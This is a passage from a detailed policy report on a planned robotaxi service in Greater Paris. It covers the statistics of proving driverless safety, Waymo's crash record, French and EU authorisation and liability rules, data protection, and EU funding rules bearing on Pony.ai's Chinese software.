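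|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vincke's target | 10⁻⁸ | "Incident", undefined | 300 million | 2,076 |
| ISO 26262, grade D | 10⁻⁸ | Random hardware failure that violates a safety goal | Engineers calculate it from component data | – |
| ISO 21448 | No fixed rate | Dangerous behaviour without a fault | Depends on the criterion chosen | – |
| EU regulation, footnote | 10⁻⁷ | Death | 30 million | 208 |

A system that meets the target could also fail the test. If its true rate were exactly 10⁻⁸, it would get through 300 million hours without an event only one time in 20. To have an 80% chance of passing, it would have to be about 13 times safer than the target. After a failure, the testers cannot keep going until the average improves, because extra chances to pass would make it easier for an unsafe system to get through. If the software is updated during the test, the earlier hours come from a system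 that is no longer on the road.

Developers can shorten the test by counting something more common than harm, such as dangerous misjudgements. Suppose one dangerous misjudgement in ten happens with somebody in the way, one in ten of those leads to an unavoidable collision, and one in ten of those collisions causes serious injury. A target of 10⁻⁸ serious injuries per hour then allows 10⁻⁵ misjudgements per hour. Testing for that takes 300,000 hours, or just over two years with 33 vehicles. But how much time this saves depends entirely on those three proportions, which are invented here and would have to be measured by a developer. Betschinske and colleagues note that the proportions can also change with the system, because an automated car influences which situations it gets into.

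### What 33 vehicles could detect

If a type of event never happened during a full year of the pilot, the partners could say with 95% confidence that its rate was below about one in 48,000 hours. That limit is about 2,000 times Vincke's rate, but low enough to be useful for injury crashes.

At 20 km/h, the fleet would cover about 2.9 million km (1.8 million miles) in that year. Human drivers would have about seven injury crashes over that distance at the benchmark rate Waymo uses for its American cities, while Waymo's own cars would have about one. Two or fewer injury crashes in Greater Paris would be reasonable evidence that the fleet was safer than the American benchmark, and a fleet as safe as Waymo's would have almost a 90% chance of staying within that limit. Human drivers would have only 0.4 serious-injury crashes at the same benchmark, so a year without any would be very weak evidence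 that the fleet was safer.

The pilot would be most informative about frequent events such as sudden stops, minimal risk manoeuvres and calls to remote assistance. If one type of event happened once every 1,000 hours, the fleet would record about 145 in a year, enough to estimate the rate to within about 16%. Vehicles approved under the EU regulation must already record many of these events. The counts would show which junctions have the most events and whether a software update reduced them. They could not be used to estimate a death rate, because nobody knows how many sudden stops by this system correspond to one fatal crash.

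If safety operators supervise the cars, a year without injuries would be evidence about the system and the operators together. When an operator brakes before the car reaches a pedestrian, the record contains no crash, and an evaluator has to work out what the system would have done alone.

### Simulation, scenario tests and safety cases

Developers fill much of the gap with simulation. They run the software through many versions of a scenario, such as a car cutting in, with different speeds, distances and sensor signal quality. They then weight each version by how often it occurs on real roads to estimate a crash rate. They can also replay recorded trips with new software and count the collisions it would have had.

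Ciuffo and colleagues accept both methods but warn that the results depend on complete scenarios and accurate models of the sensors' weaknesses. Data on the most severe crashes are scarce, so the weights for those crashes, which matter most, are the least certain. Replays are also flawed because the recorded driver behind cannot react if the new software brakes earlier than the old.

Betschinske and colleagues compared ten ways to reduce road testing and found that none could fully replace it. In their admittedly subjective ratings, virtual road testing scored well for mathematics but poorly for readiness. It also scored poorly for access, because it requires seeing all of the software's inner workings. Pony.ai would have to give an evaluator that access, but the Paris partners have so far mentioned only "aggregated operational data".

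Another approach is to split a very rare failure into more common ones. If a camera misses one pedestrian in 10,000 and a lidar independently misses one in 10,000, both miss the same pedestrian only once in 100 million encounters. A developer can feasibly measure each sensor's miss rate. But sensors often fail together, for instance in heavy rain. If the lidar misses just 1% of the pedestrians that the camera misses, the combined rate is one in a million, a hundred times higher.

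Scenario tests on a track or road check specific abilities, and a system that fails one is not ready. Under the EU regulation, a vehicle travelling at up to 60 km/h must avoid hitting an unobstructed pedestrian crossing at up to 5 km/h or an unobstructed cyclist crossing at up to 15 km/h. When another car cuts in and the vehicle is closing on it at 50 km/h, the vehicle must avoid a crash if at least 1.41 seconds remain before impact and the other car was visible early enough.

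Passing these tests is weaker evidence. A test with an unobstructed pedestrian doesn't cover a child who runs out from behind a parked van. The manufacturer has to add scenarios like this for its own operational design domain, but it can add only those that somebody has thought of. The developer also can't work out a crash rate from a list of passed tests without knowing how often each situation arises.

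A safety case combines all this evidence into a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy without a driver. It covers the design, test methods, measures and results. Waymo completes its safety case before releasing a new version of its system, and uses later crash data to check whether the process worked. Waymo also says that having a lower crash rate than human drivers does not by itself establish that a system is "safe enough".

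The main objection to a safety case is that the developer writes the argument and chooses much of the evidence. Approval authorities can inspect confidential material and order their own tests, but outsiders usually see little of that material. In Greater Paris the evidence would also come from several companies. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) requires the manufacturer to make arrangements with its suppliers and operators so that its safety management covers their work. A safety case for the Paris vehicle would therefore have to include the link between Pony.ai's software and Stellantis's brakes, and each company would have to let the others examine its part.

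### The crash record of robotaxis

Nearly all the published comparisons with human drivers concern Waymo because, unlike its American competitors, it voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage. Waymo publishes a running comparison based on the methods in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million miles by Waymo researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues. The main outside analysis is *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers.

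| | Waymo | IIHS |
|---|---|---|
| Period | To June 2026 | 2021 to 2024 |
| Driverless distance | 271.3 million miles (437 million km) | About 50 million miles (80 million km) |
| Cities or areas | Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta | The same without Atlanta |
| Human benchmark | Police-reported crashes in the same areas, adjusted for where Waymo drives | 222 billion miles by human drivers in the same places and years |
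| All police-reportable crashes | – | 68% fewer |
| Injury crashes | 82% fewer | 81% fewer |
| Crashes with serious injury or death | 95% fewer | – |

The close agreement on injuries is encouraging because IIHS cleaned the crash reports itself and decided which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. But both analyses use crash reports and mileage supplied by Waymo. The IIHS analysis also included only 64 police-reportable crashes in driverless operation, and its results varied by city: 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco, and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

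Waymo's advantage is greatest at junctions, where it had 15 injury crashes against an expected 404. It had 88 rear-end injury crashes against an expected 169, and other drivers seem to cause most crashes of this kind. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) examined federal crash reports from all American operators and found that, in the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars struck another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times they were struck. The operators wrote the reports, and Jang used a language model to classify them. Jang had no mileage for most companies, so the study shows which kinds of crash are relatively common but not how often driverless cars crash.

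Jang also found that 52% of driverless crashes involved a car with no passengers. Nobody inside those cars could be hurt, whereas a human-driven car always has at least a driver. This difference in occupancy accounted for about 42% of the gap between the shares of driverless and human crashes that caused injury. Some of the reduction in injuries may therefore come from empty cars rather than better driving. Empty cars cannot explain why Waymo had 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 86% fewer that injured cyclists.

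The human benchmark is also fairly easy to beat. It includes drunk and tired drivers and old cars, while EU manufacturers must consider "competently and carefully driven" vehicles where data exist. Waymo says no public data allow a comparison with taxis. An insurance study of 25.3 million miles partly addresses the problem by using newer human-driven cars as a second benchmark. Compared with those cars, Waymo still had 86% fewer property-damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims, as Jang (2026) recounts in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*.

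This is strong evidence that a driverless fleet can have far fewer injury crashes than the drivers around it, but it is not enough to draw a conclusion about deaths. At an average speed of 20 km/h, Waymo's whole record is about 22 million hours of driving, less than the 30 million needed to confirm the EU's example criterion even if there were no deaths.

### From American streets to Greater Paris

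None of these comparisons gives a crash rate for Pony.ai. The company has driven more than 40 million km with nobody at the wheel, about the same distance as in the insurance study. That would be enough to compare injury crashes usefully if Pony.ai published its crash data by city and software version, and if Chinese data provided a fair benchmark for human drivers.

Waymo's percentage reductions in injury crashes compared with human drivers would not apply to Paris even if Waymo ran the service. Its injury-crash rates in Phoenix and San Francisco are similar, at 0.56 and 0.67 per million miles, while the human rates are 1.95 and 6.71. Waymo's reduction is therefore 71% in Phoenix and 90% in San Francisco, mostly because the human rates differ. A robotaxi with the same crash rate in Greater Paris could show a larger or smaller reduction than in either city, depending on how safely people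 drive there.

Insurers face the same difficulty when they set a price for a new city. They combine the city's own record with experience from elsewhere, and give the local record a "credibility weight" between 0 and 1 that rises with the amount of data. In the insurance paper, Jang estimated weights of only 0.12 to 0.46 for four American areas where Waymo had driven 116 million miles in total, so more than half of each area's estimate came from the other areas. Greater Paris would start with a weight of zero, and the shared experience would come mostly from China, in different vehicles. Jang also treats each software release as a change in the risk, so older data count for less even in the same city.

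A fair comparison in Greater Paris needs crash rates for human drivers on the same roads at the same hours. France publishes an annual database of injury accidents, which Ciuffo and colleagues list as a possible source, but calculating a rate also requires the distance people drive in each area. Crash rates are generally higher late at night, and Waymo has not been able to adjust its benchmarks for this. The Paris partners want to serve off-peak travel, so comparison with a daytime average for human drivers could make their vehicles look worse than they are. The Métropole could start collecting these figures now, since they concern only human drivers.

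## The permissions needed in France and the EU

The partners need French authorisation to run a trial in 2028. To run a lasting commercial service by 2030, they need EU type approval of the vehicle and a separate authorisation to operate on particular roads. Different bodies grant these permissions, and a company that holds one still needs the others.

| | Experimentation | EU type approval | Regular automated service |
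|---|---|---|---|
| Legal text | French ordinance of August 2016, decree of March 2018 and order of April 2018 | Regulation (EU) 2022/1426, under the general vehicle Regulation 2018/858 | French ordinance of April 2021 and decree of June 2021 |
| Who applies | The organisation running the trial | The manufacturer | The system's designer, then the organiser of the service |
| Who decides | The transport minister | The approval authority of an EU country | The organiser of the service, after an opinion from a state-approved body |
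| What they must prove | They have identified the trial's risks and can control them | The driving system poses no unreasonable risk | The whole system is at least as safe as comparable transport |
| How long it lasts | A short period, renewable once | No fixed end date | As long as the service runs, subject to audits |

### The permit for a trial

According to Automobile Club's *Expérimentation des véhicules autonomes*, the transport minister decides whether to allow trials after consulting the interior minister, the road managers, the authority responsible for policing traffic on the roads involved and the relevant transport authority. A mayor's agreement is therefore not enough. Université Gustave Eiffel's *Livrable L4.1.3* (2021), a guide for teams planning shuttle trials, also directs applicants to the ministry.

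The application must include a risk analysis for the vehicle's computer systems, any security audits and the names of the people in charge of safety, according to a checklist from the legal publisher WebLex. During the trial, the permit holder reports every year on how the vehicles interact with other road users in different traffic and weather. The report must also describe dangerous situations that the applicant had not foreseen, according to a second WebLex checklist. The Métropole's evaluator could use these reports as a starting point.

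French law has allowed trials with nobody in the car since 2019, but only if a driver outside the vehicle is ready to take control at any moment. Network delays make that condition hard to meet on a busy street, so the first vans will probably carry safety operators.

The transport ministry's mobility directorate, DGITM (2023), describes an experimentation permit as renewable once and suitable for a short demonstration in a defined place. The partners cannot finish an application until they have chosen their municipalities, and they cannot build a permanent business on this permit.

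### Type approval and the limit of 1,500

Type approval concerns the vehicle. European Commission Regulation 2022/1426 lets manufacturers seek approval for driverless vehicles in three uses: carrying people or goods within a predefined area, driving a fixed route between two points, and parking themselves. A robotaxi in Greater Paris would fall under the first. The manufacturer can apply in any EU country, where the approval authority or a technical service it appoints examines the safety documents and tests the vehicle. Approval of the driving system is part of the approval of the whole vehicle, and significant design changes must be reviewed again.

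The EU regulation does not require a safety driver on board, although AFP's *Europe opening up to self-driving taxis* (2026) reported that European regulations do. It defines an "on-board operator" for systems whose safety design includes one, but that operator may not drive. Remote staff may not drive either, but they may confirm a manoeuvre while the vehicle is stationary or, after an emergency stop, have the system move it at up to 6 km/h.

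The main restriction is on numbers. Driverless vehicles are exempt from some ordinary approval rules under a small-series scheme, which limits each vehicle type to 1,500 registrations a year across the EU. The Commission has repeatedly missed or moved its dates for lifting the limit:

- In the 2022 regulation, it planned to adopt rules for unlimited production by July 2024.
- In a reply to a member of the European Parliament in May 2025, the European Commission (2025) planned to free automated parking that year and the other uses by 2026.
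- In January 2026, another reply from the European Commission (2026) called the limit the biggest remaining barrier and said that work on removing it was under way.
- In March 2026, the European Commission amended the regulation and lifted the limit for automated parking only.

The limit would not affect Bolt's first 33 vehicles and probably wouldn't stop an expansion to 30 municipalities, since 1,500 vans would give each of them 50. But all EU cities using the same van would share the 1,500, and Stellantis would have to recover the cost of its platform from a very small annual output. At 1,500 a year, one vehicle type could reach only 12,000 vehicles from 2028 to the end of 2035, so Bolt would need about nine types to meet its goal of 100,000 in Europe alone.

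New United Nations rules may help the Commission to lift the limit. On 30 July 2026 the United Nations (2026) notified governments of a draft regulation on approving automated driving systems. It takes effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the countries in the underlying agreement object. The EU would still have to add the new rules to its own approval law. For automated parking, the EU lifted the limit only after UN rules on steering and braking were in place and it had added its own safety tests.

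Type approval also does not give the right to run a service. Under the 2022 regulation, member states can still regulate the use of driverless vehicles in traffic and the safety of local transport services, and they do not have to designate any area for driverless vehicles. If Luxembourg approved the Stellantis van, France would still decide where and how it could carry passengers.

### Authorising a regular service

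France created its permanent framework with an ordinance of 14 April 2021 and a decree of 29 June 2021, which took full effect in September 2022. They allow driverless vehicles only as part of a *système de transport routier automatisé*, or automated road transport system. The system consists of the vehicles, roadside equipment, the remote control centre, and the rules for operation and maintenance, all tied to a predefined route or area. In November 2024 the government extended the framework to goods transport.

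The transport ministry's summary of the process, ecologie.gouv.fr's *Cadre règlementaire national relatif aux conditions d'utilisation des véhicules automatisés* (2022), has three stages:

1. The designer of the technical system describes what the vehicles can perceive, which manoeuvres they can make, how remote staff can intervene and what types of road they can handle.
2. The organiser of the service names the actual roads, describes the service and any equipment the roads need, and proposes a programme of tests.
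3. Before opening, the organiser reports the test results, checks that the equipment is in place and presents its agreements with the road managers.

At each stage, a state-approved body issues an opinion that is favourable, favourable with conditions, or unfavourable. The organiser then decides whether to open the service. The safety requirement follows the principle of *globalement au moins équivalent* ("overall at least equivalent") and covers passengers, staff and other people. Audits continue once the service is running.

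Remote staff must pass regular medical checks and have at least four days of training. The training covers the particular dangers of the route, how to respond to police and emergency services, and ways to stay alert in a control room.

Because the roads are part of the authorised system, the partners cannot rely on one assessment for the whole metropolis. If they start in five municipalities and expand to 30, they will have to examine the junctions, bus lanes and emergency access in each new area, even if the van and its software stay the same. They could reuse most of the work from the first stage but would have to repeat much of the second and third.

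### Can a ride-hailing company run without drivers?

In principle, the French framework allows driverless ride-hailing, because it covers services that carry passengers by road and isn't confined to buses or shuttles. The French government addresses both public and private passenger operators in its notice on the 2021 decree. According to a later report on the ministry's site, ecologie.gouv.fr, French rules allow driverless vehicles in all passenger and goods uses, although such a report does not bind the government. Ride-hailing could also work within the required predefined area, since passengers could book trips between any permitted stops inside it, but the car could not take them beyond its edge.

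Bolt cannot run driverless cars under its present VTC arrangements. VTC stands for *voiture de transport avec chauffeur*, a car with a driver, and the rules are written for cars driven by a qualified professional. A driverless car needs another legal basis, either solely as part of an automated transport system or in a new category created for it.

A commercial service by 2030 does not therefore depend on France repealing a ban. It depends on three things that do not yet exist:

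- a Stellantis vehicle with type approval for driverless use
- a clear legal status for driverless cars booked through an app, including how they relate to taxis and VTCs
- a completed safety demonstration for the roads in question

The second is the most political, because the government will have to decide whether to limit the number of cars, regulate fares or require the service to accept passengers with disabilities. The ministry's summary does not make clear who counts as the organiser of a private service. It would presumably be Bolt, in which case the company with the most to gain from opening the service would make the final decision, and the opinion of the state-approved body would be the main outside check.

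### Who answers for a crash or an offence

French law treats punishment and compensation separately, and the 2021 ordinance changed the rules on punishment. When an approved system is driving within its conditions of use, a person who has handed over control is not criminally liable for how it drives. If someone is killed or injured, the manufacturer can be liable instead, but only if a court finds it at fault. *France adapts traffic regulations to automated vehicles*, published by Polis Network, an association of European cities, describes the change as allowing drivers to delegate their responsibility.

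The 2021 decree also lists offences for which remote staff can be held responsible. An assistant who sent a car across a solid white line to get around a removal lorry could be responsible, but would not be at fault if the software broke the speed limit by itself. For offences caught on camera, the French authorities ordinarily pursue the vehicle's registered holder first, which here would be the fleet owner.

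The rules are simpler during a trial. While the system is driving, the permit holder must pay any traffic fines, and it is criminally liable for injuries if it was at fault in how it put the system into use. If Bolt applies for the permit, it takes on this liability, even for a system that Pony.ai designed. In a regular service, the liability would fall on the manufacturer, which EU law defines as the company responsible for the vehicle's type approval. The partners have not said publicly which of them that would be.

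Victims do not have to wait for the companies to settle this, because under a 1985 law known as the *loi Badinter*, the vehicle's insurer compensates people hurt in a traffic accident even if no driver was at fault. Passengers, pedestrians and cyclists lose that right only in rare cases, such as when their own inexcusable fault was the sole cause of the accident. The law applies to a vehicle's driver or its keeper, so it can cover driverless vehicles.

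If a driverless van's brakes failed and a passenger broke an arm, the fleet's insurer would pay the passenger, then try to recover the money from Stellantis, the brake supplier or Pony.ai. That dispute could last for years, because the cause might lie in how two companies' parts worked together. A new EU directive on defective products treats software as a product and makes it easier to bring claims over it. The directive covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, so it would apply to the vans planned for Paris.

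### Passenger and camera data

The service must comply with the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which applies to any company that handles personal data. It would collect passengers' names, payment details and journeys, and cabin cameras may record passengers during the ride. The car's outside cameras can also capture faces and number plates in the street all day, without people's consent.

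The companies need a legal basis for each use of this data. They must tell people what they collect, limit it to what they need, and delete it afterwards. They must assess the privacy risks before they start, because the GDPR requires this for systematic, large-scale monitoring of public places. The French data-protection authority, the CNIL, can inspect the companies and fine them.

Bolt can fairly easily inform passengers through a notice in its app, but pedestrians cannot read a privacy policy on a passing van. The companies could put a clear sign on the vehicle, blur faces before storing images, and keep only the seconds of footage around an unusual event. However, blurring can hide where a pedestrian is looking, which can help the software predict whether the person will step into the road, so developers have a reason to keep the original images for training.

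Safety rules, however, require manufacturers to collect data on how their systems perform in service, and investigators and insurers need to know whether the software was driving when a crash happened. The companies can separate data by purpose, keeping a secure crash record for investigators without giving Bolt's marketing staff video of every ride.

The companies must also agree on who is responsible for what, since each would hold part of the data. If they decide together how to use the data, the GDPR makes them joint controllers. They must then divide their duties openly, and passengers can approach either company. Stricter conditions apply if personal data leave the EU, including when engineers outside the EU view them remotely.

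### Who decides what in Greater Paris

| Body | Its power over the plan |
|---|---|
| Transport ministry | Grants permits for trials and, through its technical service, approves the bodies that assess regular services |
| Interior ministry | Gives an opinion on trials |
| Prefects and police | Prefects, who represent the state locally, control traffic on some major roads; the police enforce the traffic rules |
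| Municipalities | Mayors regulate traffic and parking on most local streets, and municipalities manage many of them |
| Departments | Manage the larger local roads that belong to them |
| Île-de-France Mobilités | Organises public transport and gives an opinion on trials that concern it |
| Métropole du Grand Paris | Coordinates the project and oversees its evaluation; has no general power over traffic or public transport |

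The Métropole, the plan's only public partner, therefore cannot grant any of the three permissions. It can still be of real help by bringing together the mayors of the area's 130 municipalities and working with the companies to choose useful routes. But a mayor who opposes the cars can refuse to join, give an unfavourable opinion or decline to provide stopping places. One reluctant municipality in the middle of the area could force the cars to take long detours.

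Île-de-France Mobilités is not a partner in the plan. *Île-de-France Mobilités lance le premier projet régional concret de navette autonome* (Kapela, 2026) reports that it is planning a network of automated shuttles and prefers collective vehicles to robotaxis. Its opinion on a trial would not bind the minister, so it could not block the plan by itself. However, the partners would need its cooperation if they wanted public subsidies for the rides, a shared ticket with the metro or stops inside bus stations.

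### What the government promised on 23 October 2026

The partners announced their plan at the Assises du véhicule autonome, a national conference organised by the transport ministry. According to Kapela (2026), in *Véhicule autonome*, the government committed there to opening a single desk where companies can handle the administrative steps for automated driving projects, and to settling a national framework for approving vehicles by the first half of 2027. It said the desk would open "soon" but gave no specific date.

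The transport minister, Philippe Tabarot, also widened the national strategy, which had favoured shuttles. Its three priorities are now shuttles for public transport, automated urban deliveries and the *véhicule de transport automatisé* (VTA), his preferred name for a robotaxi. He said VTAs would complement taxis and VTCs, and argued that a taxi driver's job includes human contact and assistance as well as driving. The new name is a sign that the government intends to make room for services like Bolt's, but Tabarot used it in a speech, which has no legal force. Companies will need to know who may run VTAs, how many, and where.

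The promised framework would arrive in time for a trial in 2028, but its value for 2030 depends on its content. France can approve small numbers of vehicles for its own roads, which might be enough for a fleet in Greater Paris, but it cannot lift the EU's limit alone. In June 2026, France and 17 other member states signed a declaration of intent to develop common principles for approval and to coordinate their permits, according to the European Commission's *EU Ministers back cross-border initiative for autonomous vehicle testbeds* (2026). That could spare Bolt from submitting the same evidence in a different form in each country.

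### Bolt's call for lighter rules

At the conference, Charlotte Eisner of Bolt also called for lighter regulation, Kapela reported. Kapela did not name any rule that Bolt wants to remove, and the case for change is much stronger for some rules than for others.

Bolt has good reason to complain that there is no way to move beyond trials. France has run 200 trials in eight years, more than half of them in public transport, and operators at the conference were still asking for an approved Level 4 vehicle. They included Gilles Taussin, head of innovation at RATP, the public company that runs the Paris metro, who said RATP had done several trials and needed to move on. A company can hardly justify paying for depots, staff and vehicles if its permit can be renewed only once. The EU's limit makes this worse by keeping each vehicle expensive.

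The arguments for keeping the safety checks are stronger. In the EU, an authority examines a vehicle before it goes on sale, whereas some other countries let manufacturers certify their own. Early scrutiny matters more for a driverless van because nobody on board can correct a mistake, and every vehicle in the fleet may make the same one. The Stellantis van has no public driving record, and a trial with 33 vehicles would be too small to reveal rare, fatal faults. If regulators also dropped the independent opinion, the public would have to rely almost entirely on the companies' own claims. The new UN rules do not remove the need for caution. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), from the international motoring federation FIA, calls them the beginning of a framework that will need further refinement.

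Even the limit of 1,500 has some safety value, since it restricts how many people a shared software fault can affect. But it is crude, because it applies equally to a new system and to one with a long clean record. Regulators could instead let a fleet grow in steps as the operator shows good results, and reduce it if the results get worse.

Most of what Bolt needs does not require lower safety standards. A legal status for VTAs, fixed deadlines for decisions and mutual acceptance of test results would give it a clearer path to a commercial service. Weakening the independent assessment or the check of each new area would reduce safety, because these let someone other than the companies find a dangerous junction or an untested brake before passengers are exposed to it.

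## The EU city programme and the question of Chinese driving software

The partners submitted their plan to ADACities, a European Commission programme that could bring them money, contact with other cities and political support, but cannot authorise a trial. The Commission wants European technology at the centre of the projects it supports, but the partners' likely software supplier is Chinese.

### What the Commission launched

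Henna Virkkunen, an executive vice-president of the European Commission, announced the ADACities initiative on 23 June 2026 at the first forum of the European Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Alliance. According to the Commission's *Autonomous Drive Ambition Cities (ADACities) Initiative to bring autonomous driving technology* (2026), Europe lags behind its competitors in putting automated vehicles on the road. The Commission wants to make city driving a profitable business for Europe's car industry. It also hopes for safer roads, cleaner air and better journeys to and from stations, including on the edges of cities.

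Participating cities are to aim for fleets of 100 or more autonomous vehicles by 2030. ERTICO, a transport partnership that took part in the forum, counts robotaxis, shuttles and advanced self-driving cars towards that target. Bolt's proposed first fleet of up to 33 vehicles would be at most a third of that minimum.

The Commission then called for expressions of interest in robotaxis, public transport shuttles and cars that drive themselves from one point to another. The CCAM Partnership's *ADACities Call for Expression of Interest Published* gives the original deadline as 30 September. The Commission later extended it to 20 October, according to Connected Automated Driving's *ADACities Call for Expression of Interest Published* (2026). Bolt, Stellantis and the Métropole announced their plan three days after that.

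An expression of interest is a statement of what a group would like to do and could contribute. It helps the Commission judge demand and plan the next stage, but it commits neither side. Selection would make a city an official participant, and a grant would give the project money under a contract.

| Step | What it gives the partners | Greater Paris in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Expression of interest | A plan on file with the Commission | Submitted, according to the partners |
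| Selection for ADACities | Recognition as a participating city | None announced |
| Horizon Europe grant | EU money, with conditions | Applications open until 16 February 2027 |

### The 39 submissions

On 4 December the Commission reported that it had received 39 expressions of interest from city-led partnerships. Its announcement, *European cities set out ambitions for autonomous mobility under ADACities*, gives general findings and does not name the partnerships. The Commission also published a full report and an annex. If either lists Greater Paris, that would confirm that the Commission had received the application, but not that it had selected it.

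Some applicants have already run automated passenger services, while others are still preparing routes and tests. Greater Paris looks closer to the second group, since the partners have not named a route or a municipality.

Many applicants want to complement public transport, as the Paris partners do, so that promise will not set Greater Paris apart. The Commission considers accessibility, fares and reliable connections as important as the performance of the vehicles. The Paris partners have not yet published fares or said whether a wheelchair user could board.

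Applicants also reported that approval procedures differ between countries and that services are hard to pay for after the test phase, two obstacles Bolt would recognise. The Commission will use the findings in further work with cities and industry, but it did not promise to remove either by a particular date.

### A €15 million call for one project

The funding comes from Horizon Europe, the EU's research and innovation programme. Cities can apply whether or not they sent an expression of interest. The Commission will hold a networking session on 10 December for those looking for partners.

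In a draft call dated 18 May 2026, the European Commission (2026) set a budget of €15 million and expected to fund a single project, which would combine five to seven city pilots in at least five EU or associated countries. Associated countries, such as the United Kingdom and Switzerland, take part in Horizon from outside the EU. At least one pilot would have to cross a border between neighbouring EU cities. The final terms may differ. Ufuk Avrupa (2026), a Turkish site on EU programmes, expected the call to close on 18 March, a month later than the actual closing date.

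Greater Paris therefore cannot win this grant alone. It would have to join cities in at least four other countries, and one of the other pilots would have to include the required border crossing. Bolt's work in Luxembourg might help meet that requirement, since the country borders France, Germany and Belgium.

France already meets one of the conditions because it signed the June declaration on cross-border testing (Katanich, *Robotaxis are coming to Europe*, 2026). The call is also open to cities in countries that plan to sign or can show they are equally ready. Twenty-two countries had signed by late September (The Brussels Times, *EU ramps up autonomous vehicle trials with new multi-country partnership*, 2026), so France's signature gives Greater Paris little advantage.

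An equal split of the €15 million would give each city between €2.1 million and €3 million. A city with a fleet of 33 would have €65,000 to €91,000 per vehicle, which would also have to cover staff, testing and evaluation. The Commission expects other public funding and private investment to pay for large-scale deployment. The Council of the EU says a separate EU fund has €20 million for digital infrastructure for autonomous driving.

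The grant would come with obligations:

- All the cities must share data, AI models and experience, possibly through a neutral European body.
- The driving service must reach the stage of a "complete and qualified" system by the end of the project.
- The cities are expected to use a common European method of evaluation.

The last of these could improve the plan, because the Métropole's evaluator would have a method the partners had not designed and could compare results with other cities. Sharing AI models would be harder to accept, because a driving model is a developer's most valuable asset and competitors might supply the other pilots. The Commission wants the arrangement to protect companies' interests but leaves them to agree on the details.

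The Commission normally has eight months from the application deadline to sign a Horizon grant, so the winners might not have a contract until October 2027. To start early in 2028, the Paris partners would need to choose their municipalities and apply for a French permit before then.

### Would European cars and Chinese software be "EU-centric"?

In its June announcement, the Commission required supported partnerships to be "EU-centric, with European OEMs and tech at the core". OEMs are carmakers. It added that this did not exclude international collaboration. The argument that the Paris plan fails this condition has four premises:

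1. A supported partnership must have European carmakers and European technology at its core.
2. The driving software is the core technology of a robotaxi service.
3. Pony.ai would supply that software in Greater Paris.
4. Pony.ai is not a European company.

Pony.ai almost certainly counts as a Chinese company for this purpose. Pony AI Inc.'s *Form 20-F* for 2025 says that it is incorporated in the Cayman Islands and has its head office in Guangzhou. It has a European division in Luxembourg, but software developed mainly outside Europe does not become European because the company has an office there. It is less certain that Pony.ai will supply the software, because the partners still call it only a "potential provider".

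The main disagreement is over which part of the service counts as the core technology. One test is to remove each part in turn. Without Bolt's app, passengers could book through another one, as they do with Uber in Zagreb. Without the Stellantis van, Pony.ai's system could drive an Arcfox SUV. Without the driving software, the van would need a driver, and Bolt can already offer rides with drivers. By this test the software is the core technology, and a European vehicle and booking platform do not make up for the software being Chinese.

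But the Commission applied its condition to partnerships, and the core of a partnership also includes who leads it, who owns the vehicles and who can dismiss a supplier. The Paris plan does better on these points, because a French public authority coordinates it and the other two partners are European companies. Charlotte Eisner of Bolt told Kapela that Bolt was the only global mobility platform "born and owned" in Europe. Pony.ai is not one of the three partners and, on paper, could be replaced.

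A very strict reading, in which every important component had to be European, would also leave few of the 39 applicants able to qualify. The Paris vehicles would use American computers from Nvidia, as would many competing vehicles. Under that reading, the Commission would have had no reason to mention international collaboration.

A European vehicle and platform are therefore probably enough for the Commission to consider the plan. But there is a fair objection that "tech" must mean something beyond "OEMs", and that a booking app is a weak example of it when the purpose is to help Europe catch up in automated driving. The partners would have a stronger case if Stellantis controlled the interface between the van and the software, European staff ran the fleet, and a European developer had a real chance to supply later vehicles.

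### Whether Pony.ai could join a Horizon project

The grant has firmer rules than the June announcement. In 2023 the EU barred Chinese organisations from Horizon projects that bring technology close to the market, and in 2026 it extended the ban to most research projects, according to Science|Business' *Here's how EU research participation rules are changing, starting this year* (2026). The ADACities call is for an "Innovation Action", the close-to-market type of project covered by the 2023 ban.

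The European Commission's *Horizon Europe Work Programme 2026-2027 15. General Annexes* (2026) bars organisations established in China from taking part in an Innovation Action in any role, including as an unpaid partner, a subcontractor or a third party that lends equipment. The Commission can make exceptions in individual cases.

The rules are looser for companies established in Europe but controlled from China. The ban covers them only if the particular call mentions it, as UKRO's *Summary of EC Webinar on Novelties in the Implementation Strategy* also explains. The May draft of the ADACities call does not exclude them, although AI and autonomous systems are among the sensitive technologies for which the Commission can add an exclusion. The omission could be deliberate, since an earlier draft, the European Commission's *Horizon Europe Work Programme 2026-2027 14. Horizontal Activities*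 (2026), restricts high-risk telecoms suppliers in a neighbouring call for a media platform.

It could also be an oversight. The draft requires "European entities" as defined by eligibility conditions "defined above", but no such conditions appear earlier in the text. Whether Pony.ai is eligible depends on whether the final call includes them and on which of Pony.ai's companies would take part.

| Company that would take part | Position under the May 2026 texts |
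|---|---|
| A Pony.ai company established in China | Barred from every role unless the Commission grants an exception |
| The parent company in the Cayman Islands | Not eligible for funding by default; might join as an unpaid partner if the Commission does not treat it as established in China |
| A Pony.ai company established in Luxembourg | Could take part and receive funding unless the final call excludes Chinese-controlled companies |

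The Luxembourg route is the most promising, but if engineers employed by a company in Guangzhou adapted the software to the Stellantis van as part of the project, that company could count as a barred subcontractor. The partners might try to buy the driving system as finished equipment instead, since ordinary suppliers are not on the list of barred roles. But it would be hard to describe the system as finished when it still needs new sensor positions, a new brake interface and training on French roads.

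None of this would stop the partners from paying for a trial themselves and seeking the same French permit. They would lose EU funding of a few million euros at most, along with the Commission's support and access to other cities' data.

### The security and industrial concerns

The Commission gives three reasons for restricting Chinese-controlled companies in sensitive projects: dependence on a foreign supplier, leakage of technology and foreign interference. It points to Chinese laws on national security, cybersecurity and data, and to state policies that encourage the transfer of foreign technology. It does not accuse Pony.ai or any other robotaxi company of wrongdoing.

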